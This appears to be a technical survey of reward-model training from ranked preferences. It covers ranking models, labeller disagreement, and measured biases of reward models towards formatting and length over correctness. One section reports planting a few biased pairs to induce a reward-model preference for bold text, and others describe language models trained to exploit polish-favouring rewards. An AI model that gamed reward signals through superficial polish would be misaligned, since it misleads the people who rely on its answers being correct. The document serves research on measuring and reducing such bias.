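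Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect of near-copies using descriptions of Paris by GPT-4o mini. The same model played three types of labeller who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies to the data changed the topic that the standard reward model scored highest from romance to art, while the weighted model's rewards stayed roughly the same. The test shows that the problem can occur, but Procaccia and colleagues say that it doesn't show how common the problem is. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair of responses, whereas developers often sample new responses for each comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single response.

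How the method handles restyled copies depends heavily on how it measures similarity. If formatting greatly lowers the measured similarity, the method treats a bulleted version as a new answer and gives it close to full weight. The proviso about labellers also matters. In the example with 55% and 45% of labellers, the two wrong answers differ only in formatting, but labellers disagree about whether that formatting is good or bad. If the two shared one answer's weight, the correct answer would still be ahead, so the original order wouldn't be restored. The weights can stop the number of copies from distorting the value of content, but they don't remove a formatting bonus that labellers' choices support.

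Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how a reward model's internal representation determines which responses count as different. If the representation leaves out formatting, restyled copies of a response must get the same score, which loses information about preferences. But a more detailed representation can expose cycles in the pooled preferences, which no set of single scores can fit. The paper shows that a reward model's avoidable loss is exactly the sum of two parts, one from lost information and one from preferences that single scores can't fit. In its experiments, with data including sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, a representation of intermediate size often had the lowest total. Leaving out formatting might therefore do little harm if labellers disagree about formatting, and more if they agree that a table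 helps.

Procaccia and colleagues also prove that when even two labellers have different rewards, no method, including weighting, can reliably recover the average of their rewards from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose 60% of choices favour a correct answer over a flawed one. Both labellers might favour the correct answer by 0.41 points. Or one might favour it by 10 points while the other prefers the flawed answer by 1.39, perhaps because it reads better. Both cases produce the same 60% split, but the average is 0.41 in the first and 4.3 in the second.

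### Ranking models that allow for context

Another approach is to replace the Plackett-Luce model. In *Choosing to Rank*, Ragain and Ugander (2019) still treat a ranking as a series of choices, but let the odds between two items depend on what else is available. In one of their models, an item's appeal depends on its pairwise relations with the other items in the set. Another derives the choice probabilities from a random process that moves between the items. Both models include Plackett-Luce as a special case, and both predicted new rankings better than it did on data from sushi preferences, elections, car races and search results. The improvement came mainly from the later places, since all the models predicted the top item about equally well.

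These models can fit the lists of A, B and B2 perfectly. They can learn that A wins half the time against both copies together, and never wins against B2 once B has been picked. But they use the same probabilities for the last two items in a list as for a fresh comparison of those two, so they would predict that A always loses to B2 when a labeller sees only that pair. A actually wins half of those comparisons. Relaxing the independence of irrelevant alternatives isn't enough, because the choices at different stages also depend on each other.

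A better repair, suggested by the noisy sort, is to let B and B2 share most of their random error, so that a labeller who overrates the wrong answer overrates both copies. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) lists several other models in which preferences can depend on context, including the Mallows model, in which rankings are less likely the more they differ from a central one.

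Any context-dependent ranking model is harder to use for training a language model. Items such as types of sushi appear in many rankings, but a sampled response may appear in only one, so the ranking model would have to predict from the text how responses affect each other. Reinforcement learning also requires one number for each response. If a response's appeal depends on the responses it is compared with, the developer has to choose those responses to get that number.

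### Are the lower ranks less reliable?

If the Plackett-Luce model is right, the weights on correctness and formatting should be about the same whether we fit only the first choices or the whole ranking. Economists have often found otherwise. Chapman and Staelin reported in 1982 that the lower ranks seemed noisier, and Hausman and Ruud found in 1987 that the weights moved towards zero as they used more of each ranking. The usual explanation was that people take less care over options they don't want. Hausman and Ruud therefore gave each stage of the ranking its own scale, a single factor that multiplies all the weights at that stage.

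In 2014 Yan and Yoo offered a different explanation. They showed that the weights can shrink in this way even when people rank every item with equal care, if the errors don't follow the Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel error is very rarely far below average, so a response near the bottom is usually there because its score is low. With normally distributed errors, a good response more often ends up near the bottom by chance. The lower ranks then look more random than the Plackett-Luce model predicts, so fitting the model shrinks the weights.

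Nair, Bhat and colleagues tested this in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis* by simulating rankings of eight items with known weights of 1 and −1. They drew the errors from four distributions with the same variance. With Gumbel errors, the Plackett-Luce weights stayed stable as more ranks were used. With normal, logistic or uniform errors, the weights shrank, much as they would if people had filled in the lower ranks carelessly. The rank-ordered probit, which assumes normal errors, was much more stable in those three cases, but its weights grew with more ranks when the errors were Gumbel.

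They then fitted both models to real rankings. When 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms, the lower ranks appeared less reliable under the Plackett-Luce model, but there was no significant decline under the probit. In 903 rankings of hypothetical minibuses by operators in Hong Kong, reliability declined under both models, though much less under the probit. People probably do become less careful in some tasks, but the Plackett-Luce model exaggerates the effect.

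In the restyled-copy example with A, B and B2, adding the second rank moved the gap from +0.69 to −0.25, even though every labeller was perfectly consistent about content. A change in the weights with depth is therefore not enough to show that labellers were careless.

If carelessness only adds noise, it shrinks the weights on content and polish together. It would be more serious if labellers changed their criteria partway down the list, for example by carefully choosing the best of nine answers by content, then sorting the others by how tidy they look.

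Suppose labellers choose the best of the four answers about ice using a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on formatting, then rank the other three using 0 on correctness and 2 on formatting. Fitting a Plackett-Luce model with one pair of weights to the whole ranking gives 0.62 for correctness and 1.03 for formatting. The fitted model gives the plain correct answer only a 40% chance of beating the formatted wrong one, even though formatting had no effect on which answer came first. Training only on first choices would recover the weights of 2 and 0, and a loss that emphasises the top of the ranking would bring the estimates closer to them. Hausman and Ruud's correction wouldn't help, because it rescales both weights at each stage without changing their ratio.

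Nobody appears to have tested whether labellers of language model responses change their criteria in this way. A researcher could test this by measuring each response's correctness and formatting, then fitting separate weights for them at each stage, an approach Allison and Christakis set out in 1994. The answers remaining at every stage would need to include both plain correct ones and formatted wrong ones. Otherwise, a change in the weights could reflect which answers were left rather than a change in the labellers' criteria.

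### When agreement looks like importance

As we saw earlier, score gaps measure agreement, because the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models assume noise of a fixed size. Suppose 95% of labellers prefer a formatted answer to a plain copy, and 60% prefer a correct answer to one with a subtle error. The fitted gaps are

$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.41$$

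Formatting appears to matter about seven times as much as correctness, but many labellers may have missed the error. The 60% preference for the correct answer could arise if a fifth of labellers noticed the error and all considered it decisive, while the rest guessed.

The model's error carries over to comparisons that labellers never made. If we add the two contributions, the model predicts that the formatted answer with the factual error beats the plain correct one by 2.54 points, or 93% of the time. If the labellers who catch the factual error always reject that answer, and the others choose by formatting as before, the true figure is 76%. Even 76% reflects what labellers notice more than what they value, because the correct answer would always have won if all of them had checked the facts.

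Gaps are also very sensitive to small changes in agreement when labellers are nearly unanimous. Raising agreement from 95% to 99% adds 1.65 to the gap, more than raising it from 50% to 80%. Katkuri and colleagues report that Xu and Kankanhalli showed that a small change in a nearly certain preference can disproportionately affect other predictions in both models, although Plackett-Luce is less sensitive. Obvious formatting is more likely than a subtle error to produce nearly certain preferences.

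Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison and discard the size of the majority, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes. With three labellers per comparison, majority voting makes the imbalance slightly worse. The majority would favour formatting 99.3% of the time and correctness 64.8% of the time, giving gaps of 4.92 and 0.61. With a very large panel, far larger than most datasets have, both preferences would look unanimous and the gaps would no longer reflect how many people noticed each difference.

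### Modelling disagreement separately

A variance-aware reward model gives each response two numbers, an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ that represents how much judgements of it vary. In the version that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study, the errors are normal and the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

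where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A 60% preference could now come from a small difference with little noise or a large difference with a lot. In the example, correctness and formatting could have the same effect on the average reward if the noise were about 6.5 times as large in the comparison involving the subtle error.

We can't tell from pairwise choices whether that is so, because multiplying every reward and standard deviation by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for whether it clears a low quality threshold and one for whether it clears a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 2, a response that clears them 84% and 16% of the time has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that clears them 69% and 31% of the time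 has the same average but a standard deviation of 2. Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are enough to identify the average and the standard deviation.

Existing datasets rarely include such labels, so the researchers generated them with another reward model or a language model as judge. The table shows the accuracy of reward models trained on two datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. RewardBench is a general test of reward models, and PPE-P tests how well they predict human preferences.

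| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Variance without thresholds | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Variance with thresholds from a reward model | 82.1% | 56.3% | 82.7% | 63.0% |

Adding the variance alone made little difference, as the theory suggests. Adding the thresholds improved RewardBench results considerably, but accuracy on human preferences fell on one dataset and rose on the other. Some of the gain may also have come from information in the model-supplied labels, whether or not modelling the variance helped.

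The standard deviation could still help against polish. Suppose an error lowers an answer's value by 5 points for the 20% who notice it and not at all for the rest. The average loss is 1 point, and the standard deviation is 2. If everyone values formatting at 1.5 points, a formatted answer with the error averages 0.5, above a plain correct answer at 0. A cautious score, set at the 10th percentile of the predicted rewards, would give the flawed answer about −2.1 and leave the correct one at 0 if we ignore other noise.

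Fang and colleagues found that using cautious scores of this kind to choose among candidate responses led to better choices, as measured by another reward model. However, these scores also penalise a correct answer if labellers disagree about it because it is technical or unexpected. The method can represent disagreement, but it doesn't show which labellers are right or separate the average reward into content and polish. If the model that supplies the threshold labels is biased towards markdown, the average reward probably will be too.

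### Training for unreliable rankings

Distributionally robust listwise optimisation, described earlier, treats the ranking itself as uncertain by mixing the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss with a share of the loss for the least likely ranking. Wu and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings either by swapping the two neighbouring responses with the closest ratings or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. The table shows how well models based on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B language model reproduced clean rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

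| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, 5% share | Robust, 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close neighbours swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response on top in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

A 5% share helped most when the top response was wrong, although even then the model recovered little of the true order. A 10% share did worse than the ordinary loss in all three rows, so the share needs careful tuning.

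These corruptions don't resemble a consistent preference for polish. If labellers reliably put formatted answers first, the rankings contain a stable pattern, and nothing in the robust loss marks that pattern as unwanted. The loss may even increase the weight of formatting relative to correctness. For a single pair, a 10% share of corruptions has the same effect as lowering the agreement by a tenth, from 95% to 85.5% for formatting and from 60% to 54% for correctness. The gap falls from 2.94 to 1.77 for formatting and from 0.41 to 0.16 for correctness, so formatting now appears to matter eleven times as much as correctness instead of seven. If fewer than about 56% of labellers preferred the correct answer, the robust loss would set its advantage to zero.

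## How much do trained reward models favour polish?

The labellers in the examples so far were imaginary, but real evaluators sometimes put polish ahead of accuracy. Wu and Aji found in 2023 that evaluators sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues cite this result in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) and look for similar preferences in the data developers use to train reward models.

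In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two anonymous models, the winning responses averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose responses with more bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

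As with the French votes, these differences don't show whether polish caused the wins or accompanied better answers, but a reward model can learn to reward polish in either case. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites findings that the longer response wins 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong link between length and reward.

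### Pairs that differ in one feature

Zhang and colleagues isolated formatting by taking responses that contained a feature, such as bold text, and removing only that feature, which gave 200 pairs per feature. The table shows how often each judge or reward model preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. A judge or model with no preference would be near 50%, though with 200 pairs chance could move the figure by about seven points either way.

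| Judge or reward model | Method | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted to judge | 89.5% | 71% or 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Writes a judgement | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model-8B | Compares two responses directly | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Combines scores for several attributes | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
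| FsfairX-8B | Bradley-Terry | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-8B | Bradley-Terry | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | DPO | 37.5% | 50% or 82% | 26.5% | 58% |

Two cells contain two figures because the paper's summary and its detailed results give different numbers. All the models except Zephyr clearly preferred bold text, but their preferences on emojis differed, so a reward model doesn't necessarily favour every kind of polish. FsfairX preferred responses without emojis or exclamation marks, and Zhang and colleagues point out that its preferences matched the patterns in its training data.

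A reward model can prefer polish consistently but only slightly. If it added a hundredth of a point for bold text, it would prefer the bold version in every pair here, but that bonus would almost never outweigh the penalty for an error.

Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting outweighed content. In one, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers were correct, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one. When the researchers bolded parts of the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one. These are only two selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

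### Planting a preference for bold text

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference for bold text or lists, studying each feature in a separate run. They started with pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and deleted every example that contained the feature. They then added a few pairs that differed only in that feature, always marking the formatted version as the winner, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B.

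| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few can have such a large effect because they supply nearly all the evidence about bold text, and the preference goes the same way in every one.

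Ordinary data can have the same effect. When the researchers trained on UltraFeedback without deleting the formatted responses or planting any pairs, the reward model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

### How training amplifies the preference

A language model trained against such a reward model formats more of its responses. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a reward model that favoured both bold text and lists, drawing more responses raised the share of chosen responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model that had no planted pairs.

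Training the language model itself had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues began with a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text and trained it in three ways. In offline DPO, the model generates all its responses before training starts. In iterative DPO, it generates new ones in each of three rounds, and the reward model ranks them. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, also uses fresh responses. The next table gives the share of answers to AlpacaEval prompts that contained each feature, and two measures of quality.

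| Model | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |

The AlpacaEval win rate tripled under iterative DPO, while the maths score rose by less than four points. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge and corrects for length but not for bold text, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for bold text. The increase in bold text didn't depend on planted pairs. Another team started from the same model, trained it using a reward model with more preference data, and found bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

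Fresh responses seem to affect the bias more than additional prompts do. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative model was about as biased as the offline model was after 60,000. In later rounds, the reward model ranks responses that are already more formatted, so the preference for formatting compounds.

A newer experiment found a similar effect on length. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, trained the language model Qwen3-4B with the public reward model RM-Mistral-7B. Qwen3-4B's average response grew from 274 to 331 words. Claude Sonnet 5's rating of the responses' quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10, while its rating of their unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74.

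### Setting content against style in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark like the example of the four answers about ice, but with three styles instead of two. It has a correct response and a wrong one for each of about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each response comes in three versions, one concise, one detailed in plain text, and one detailed with markdown.

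GPT-4o wrote most of the responses. For chat prompts, the researchers had it insert factual errors into correct answers, and people then checked the results. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find a correct one and a wrong one. For safety prompts, the correct response either refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming.

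Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The benchmark reports accuracy on three groups of three:

| Group | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Easy | The correct response has the more elaborate style |
| Normal | Both responses have the same style |
| Hard | The wrong response has the more elaborate style |

The two reward models from the ice example would both score 100% on easy and normal comparisons. On hard ones, the model that adds 2 for correctness and 1 for formatting would also score 100%, while the model with the bonuses reversed would score 0%. A score below 50% on the hard group means the reward model usually gives the wrong answer a higher reward when that answer is more elaborate.

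In one of the researchers' examples, a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19.

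Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The most accurate on average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Thirteen of the twenty models with the highest averages scored below 50% on the hard comparisons. FsfairX, which preferred bold text in nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, scored 93% on easy chat comparisons and 19% on hard ones. A few models did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model whose implicit reward the researchers used as a score, reached 57.5% on the easy group and 69.4% on the hard one.

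Scoring attributes separately didn't solve the problem. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a much larger model from Nvidia, gives each response separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Its correctness scores separated right from wrong responses well in safety, but in mathematics and code the scores of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

RM-Bench's hard group measures more than formatting, because the versions of each answer aren't exact copies in different styles. The correct chat answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) when concise, 351 when detailed and 423 with markdown. The longer versions may be more complete, which is a matter of content quality. Removing markdown seems to have removed information too. The correct markdown answer about Schrödinger's cat describes the box, the radioactive atom and the poison, which the detailed plain version leaves out. In the safety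 prompts, the correct markdown responses are more than twice as long as the plain ones. A reward model may therefore prefer an elaborate wrong answer partly because it is otherwise more informative.

Performance on the hard group seems to predict how a reward model affects training. In an experiment with four reward models, those with higher hard accuracy in chat produced language models whose benchmark results depended less on length and markdown. RM-Bench scores also correlated more strongly with performance on maths, code and safety tasks than RewardBench scores did (0.55 compared with 0.21). With so few models, neither correlation was statistically significant.

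### Scores from 2026

For a recent baseline, Wang, Donoway and Murfet used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B five times on the same 2024 preference dataset. The model averaged 87.6% on easy comparisons, 70.6% on normal ones and 42.4% on hard ones. It scored 77.4% on RewardBench 2, so a model can do respectably on a general test and still strongly favour style.

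We can use the three accuracies to estimate how much style matters relative to correctness. Suppose we treat each accuracy as a Bradley-Terry probability, with a correctness advantage $a$ and a style advantage $b$:

$$\log\frac{0.876}{0.124} \approx a+b, \qquad \log\frac{0.706}{0.294} \approx a, \qquad \log\frac{0.424}{0.576} \approx a-b$$

Setting $a$ to 0.84 and $b$ to 1.13 reproduces all three accuracies to within one percentage point. On average, a more elaborate style counted for about a third more than correctness. This is only a rough summary, because "style" here includes the extra detail in longer responses, and the ratio probably varies a great deal between domains.

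The BiasReducer results differ clearly between domains. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five public reward models on RM-Bench's hard comparisons before correcting any biases.

| Reward model | All hard pairs | Chat | Code | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 31.5% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 83.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3% | 19.1% | 24.9% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
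| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 30.5% | 32.3% | 31.4% | 89.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 32.6% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 93.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% | 79.1% |
| Average | 52.5% | 26.1% | 32.4% | 40.9% | 84.7% |

The average of 52.5% is higher than the 2024 results, but it counts every pair equally, and a third of the prompts are about safety. RM-Bench normally gives the four domains equal weight, which lowers the average to 46.0%. Leaving out safety would lower it further, to about 33%. Style rarely hides the better response in safety pairs, because refusing a harmful request is so different from complying with it. A single wrong fact in a chat answer is much easier to miss.

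Most of these models date from 2024, and the newest, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, is also the smallest. It belongs to a series of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe the series as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias, so the five-model average probably understates how well the best public reward models do. Even so, the 1.7B model chose the elaborate wrong answer in about two-thirds of the hard chat comparisons.

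Liu, Miao and colleagues also tested the models on JudgeBiasBench, which covers superficial attributes such as length, an authoritative tone and flattery. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.9% and averaged 67.0%.

### When voters chose the plainer answer

RM-Bench uses a language model to rewrite its responses. Liu, Miao and colleagues built another test, Arena-StyleConflict, from responses that real users had compared. They started with about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes and kept English conversations with a single prompt, no code and a clear winner. They then looked for pairs in which the voter chose the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. The final test has 1,000 such pairs.

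The reward models agreed with the voters only 32.8% of the time on average:

| Reward model | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% |

These figures are hard to interpret because the test includes only votes that went against the longer response. Suppose that in every pair, 60% of voters would prefer the longer response. The test would include only the other 40% of votes, so a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would score zero. A low score could therefore reflect either an excessive preference for polish or an accurate prediction of what most users like. A fairer measure would also include the pairs in which voters chose the longer response.

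The test also doesn't hold content fixed, so voters may have chosen the shorter response because it was more accurate or because they wanted a brief answer. This may be why its results differ so much from RM-Bench's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B has the best overall score on RM-Bench's hard comparisons but the second-worst score on this test. InternLM2 has the best score on it, although it got only 19% of RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons right.

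A reward model should also change its preference when the user asks for a particular style. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, they wrote a prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. A reward model that ranked the responses in the same order for every prompt would pick the right one 25% of the time. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, did so about 49% of the time, so its preferences clearly respond to the requested style but often fail to match it.

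### Does the choice of loss matter?

None of these five papers compares a Plackett-Luce or rank-weighted loss with a pairwise one on style bias. The closest is RM-Bench, in which Liu, Yao and colleagues compared DPO-trained language models with ordinary reward models trained on the same four preference datasets, but both methods learn from pairs. The table shows their accuracy on easy and hard comparisons. If easy accuracy is much higher than hard accuracy, the model favours elaborate styles.

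| Training data | DPO, easy | DPO, hard | Reward model, easy | Reward model, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 53.6% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 49.7% |
| StackExchange | 79.5% | 37.2% | 86.7% | 23.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 82.8% | 29.5% | 87.0% | 15.5% |
| Nectar | 86.7% | 25.4% | 61.5% | 45.4% |

DPO favoured elaborate styles less on three of the datasets and much more on Nectar. The choice of data had an even larger effect. With DPO, easy accuracy was 16 points lower than hard accuracy after training on HH-RLHF, but 61 points higher after training on Nectar. The same loss can therefore train a model to prefer plain or elaborate answers, depending on the data.

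DPO had higher average accuracy on all four datasets, but this advantage depended on the reference model. When the researchers scored responses by the trained model's probabilities alone, average accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. Zhou and Li found the opposite ordering on RMGAP, where a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B beat a DPO model with the same base by 62.7% to 55.4% in pairwise comparisons. These results don't show that either method is generally better at handling style.

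RMGAP's "Listwise" entry refers to a way of prompting a judge, not a training loss. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, reached 58.2% pairwise accuracy in this mode, compared with 43.8% in the "Pointwise" mode. The gain came from changing how the model scored responses, so it isn't evidence about the effect of training a reward model with a listwise loss.

The theory in the earlier sections suggests that changing the loss could increase or reduce the bonus for polish but wouldn't reliably remove it, though we don't have a direct comparison to test this. The large differences between datasets in RM-Bench suggest that changing the data would usually have a larger effect.

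An experiment could test this by training the same base model with each loss on the same ranked lists, such as UltraFeedback's lists of four, then comparing easy, normal and hard accuracy. Hard accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across Wang, Donoway and Murfet's five training runs. If the other losses were equally stable, five runs of each would be enough to detect a difference of about two points.

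## Does it help to build lists in which only content or only polish varies?

If a reward model's preference for polish depends more on the data than on the loss, developers can try building lists in which only content or only polish varies. A feature that adds the same amount to every score in a list cancels out of the loss, so developers can control what the model learns from a ranking by choosing which features vary. The model can learn only about content if every answer has the same format, and only about polish if every answer makes the same claims.

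Holding polish fixed doesn't teach a model to ignore it, though. Suppose a reward model adds 1 for correctness and 2 for formatting, and we train it on plain answers ranked by correctness. The correctness bonus grows, perhaps enough to outweigh formatting, but the formatting bonus gets zero gradient and stays at 2. To remove it, we need lists in which formatting varies without affecting the ranking.

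### Captions that get worse one error at a time

Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, built lists with fixed presentation for models that describe videos. They started with a detailed, accurate caption for each video. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then rewrote it repeatedly, each time adding one error of a randomly chosen type while keeping the structure, length and earlier errors. In a simplified example, a dog playing with a toy becomes a cat playing with a toy, and then a cat playing with a child. The captions are ranked by their number of errors, so nobody has to judge them. The team inspected 100 of these chains and found that 89 had kept the right order. Eight of the 11 failures came from errors already in the first caption.

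The team trained two small models on the chains with the listwise version of DPO, which uses the Plackett-Luce loss. They compared it with ordinary DPO and with multi-preference optimisation (MPO), which treats the top caption as the winner and all the others as losers, without ranking the losers. Claude then scored the captions the trained models wrote from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for one of two video collections. "Relevance" covers both accuracy and staying on the subject.

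| Model and method | Relevance | Descriptiveness | Order of events | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionLM, DPO | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.78 | 9.43 |
| PerceptionLM, MPO | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.80 | 9.42 |
| PerceptionLM, Plackett-Luce | 7.67 | 7.72 | 7.93 | 9.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, DPO | 7.33 | 7.25 | 7.60 | 9.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MPO | 7.35 | 7.27 | 7.66 | 9.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Plackett-Luce | 7.46 | 7.40 | 7.75 | 9.40 |

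Plackett-Luce came first on every measure, but never by more than 0.13 points. A second judge model gave similar results. People who compared PerceptionLM's captions for 100 videos preferred Plackett-Luce to MPO 53% of the time and to DPO 56% of the time, but both figures could be due to chance. These rates rose to 60% and 61% when the team trained MPO and DPO on captions with separately inserted errors instead of chains, but in that comparison the data differed as well as the loss.

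Even the comparison on the same chains is unequal, because DPO used only the top two captions and Plackett-Luce used them all. A fairer test would apply DPO to every pair in the chain. The study's closest equivalent is RankNet, the unweighted pairwise loss, which scored 4.91 for relevance against 5.27 for Plackett-Luce, with a judge that gave lower marks. But RankNet had no reference model, which Blume and colleagues suggest explains the gap.

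When the team froze the part of Qwen2.5-VL that processes video and trained only the language part, Plackett-Luce and DPO scored almost the same for relevance (7.34 and 7.33). Plackett-Luce scored higher only when the video part was trained too. That makes sense if captions in a chain differ in little except their accuracy, because the model then has to process the video more accurately to rank them.

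The shared style can still affect training. The models lost their ability to write coherently unless the team added a small loss for reproducing the best caption word by word. Because this loss doesn't compare captions, the shared style doesn't cancel out, and the models learn it along with the content.

### Documents with the same text and different layouts

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DOCREWARD*, did the reverse, varying the layout while keeping the text nearly the same. Their reward model scores a document's structure and style, including margins, headings and fonts, from images of its pages. They collected well-designed Word documents written by people, extracted the text and used language models to lay it out again. This produced 117,108 training pairs. A new version could differ from the original by up to 20 words.

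If a pair included the original, the original always counted as the winner. If both versions were generated, a language model compared them with the original and picked the one whose presentation was closer to it. The model agreed with human experts on 92.5% of the 120 pairs the team checked.

For the test set, three PhD students ranked several versions of each document, and the team split the rankings into 1,443 pairs. The students agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the two annotators in *Judging the Judges* hardly agreed about markdown and prose. Detailed guidelines probably helped the students agree, and a misaligned form is easier to fault than a bulleted paragraph.

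The larger of two DocReward models matched the human rankings on 82.3% of pairs. GPT-5 matched them on 67.7% when it scored the documents one at a time and 68.9% when it was given both together.

Because the human-made version always won in training, DocReward might have learned to recognise human work instead of good layout. A further test makes it unlikely that it learned only this. GPT-5 laid out the same text eight times, so recognising human work could not help DocReward choose between the versions. DocReward, GPT-5 and a random selector each picked one version, and an annotator ranked the three picks. DocReward's picks won 60.8% of their comparisons and lost 16.9%, while GPT-5's won 37.7% and lost 40.0%.

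Liu, Zhao and colleagues also used DocReward to improve models that generate documents. They scored content and polish separately, using one reward for preserving the text and DocReward for the layout, and counted the layout score only if the text was close enough to the source. Compared with using the text reward alone, this improved GPT-4o's average place in a human ranking of six systems from 2.70 to 2.02. The average place of Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller model, improved from 4.06 to 2.84.

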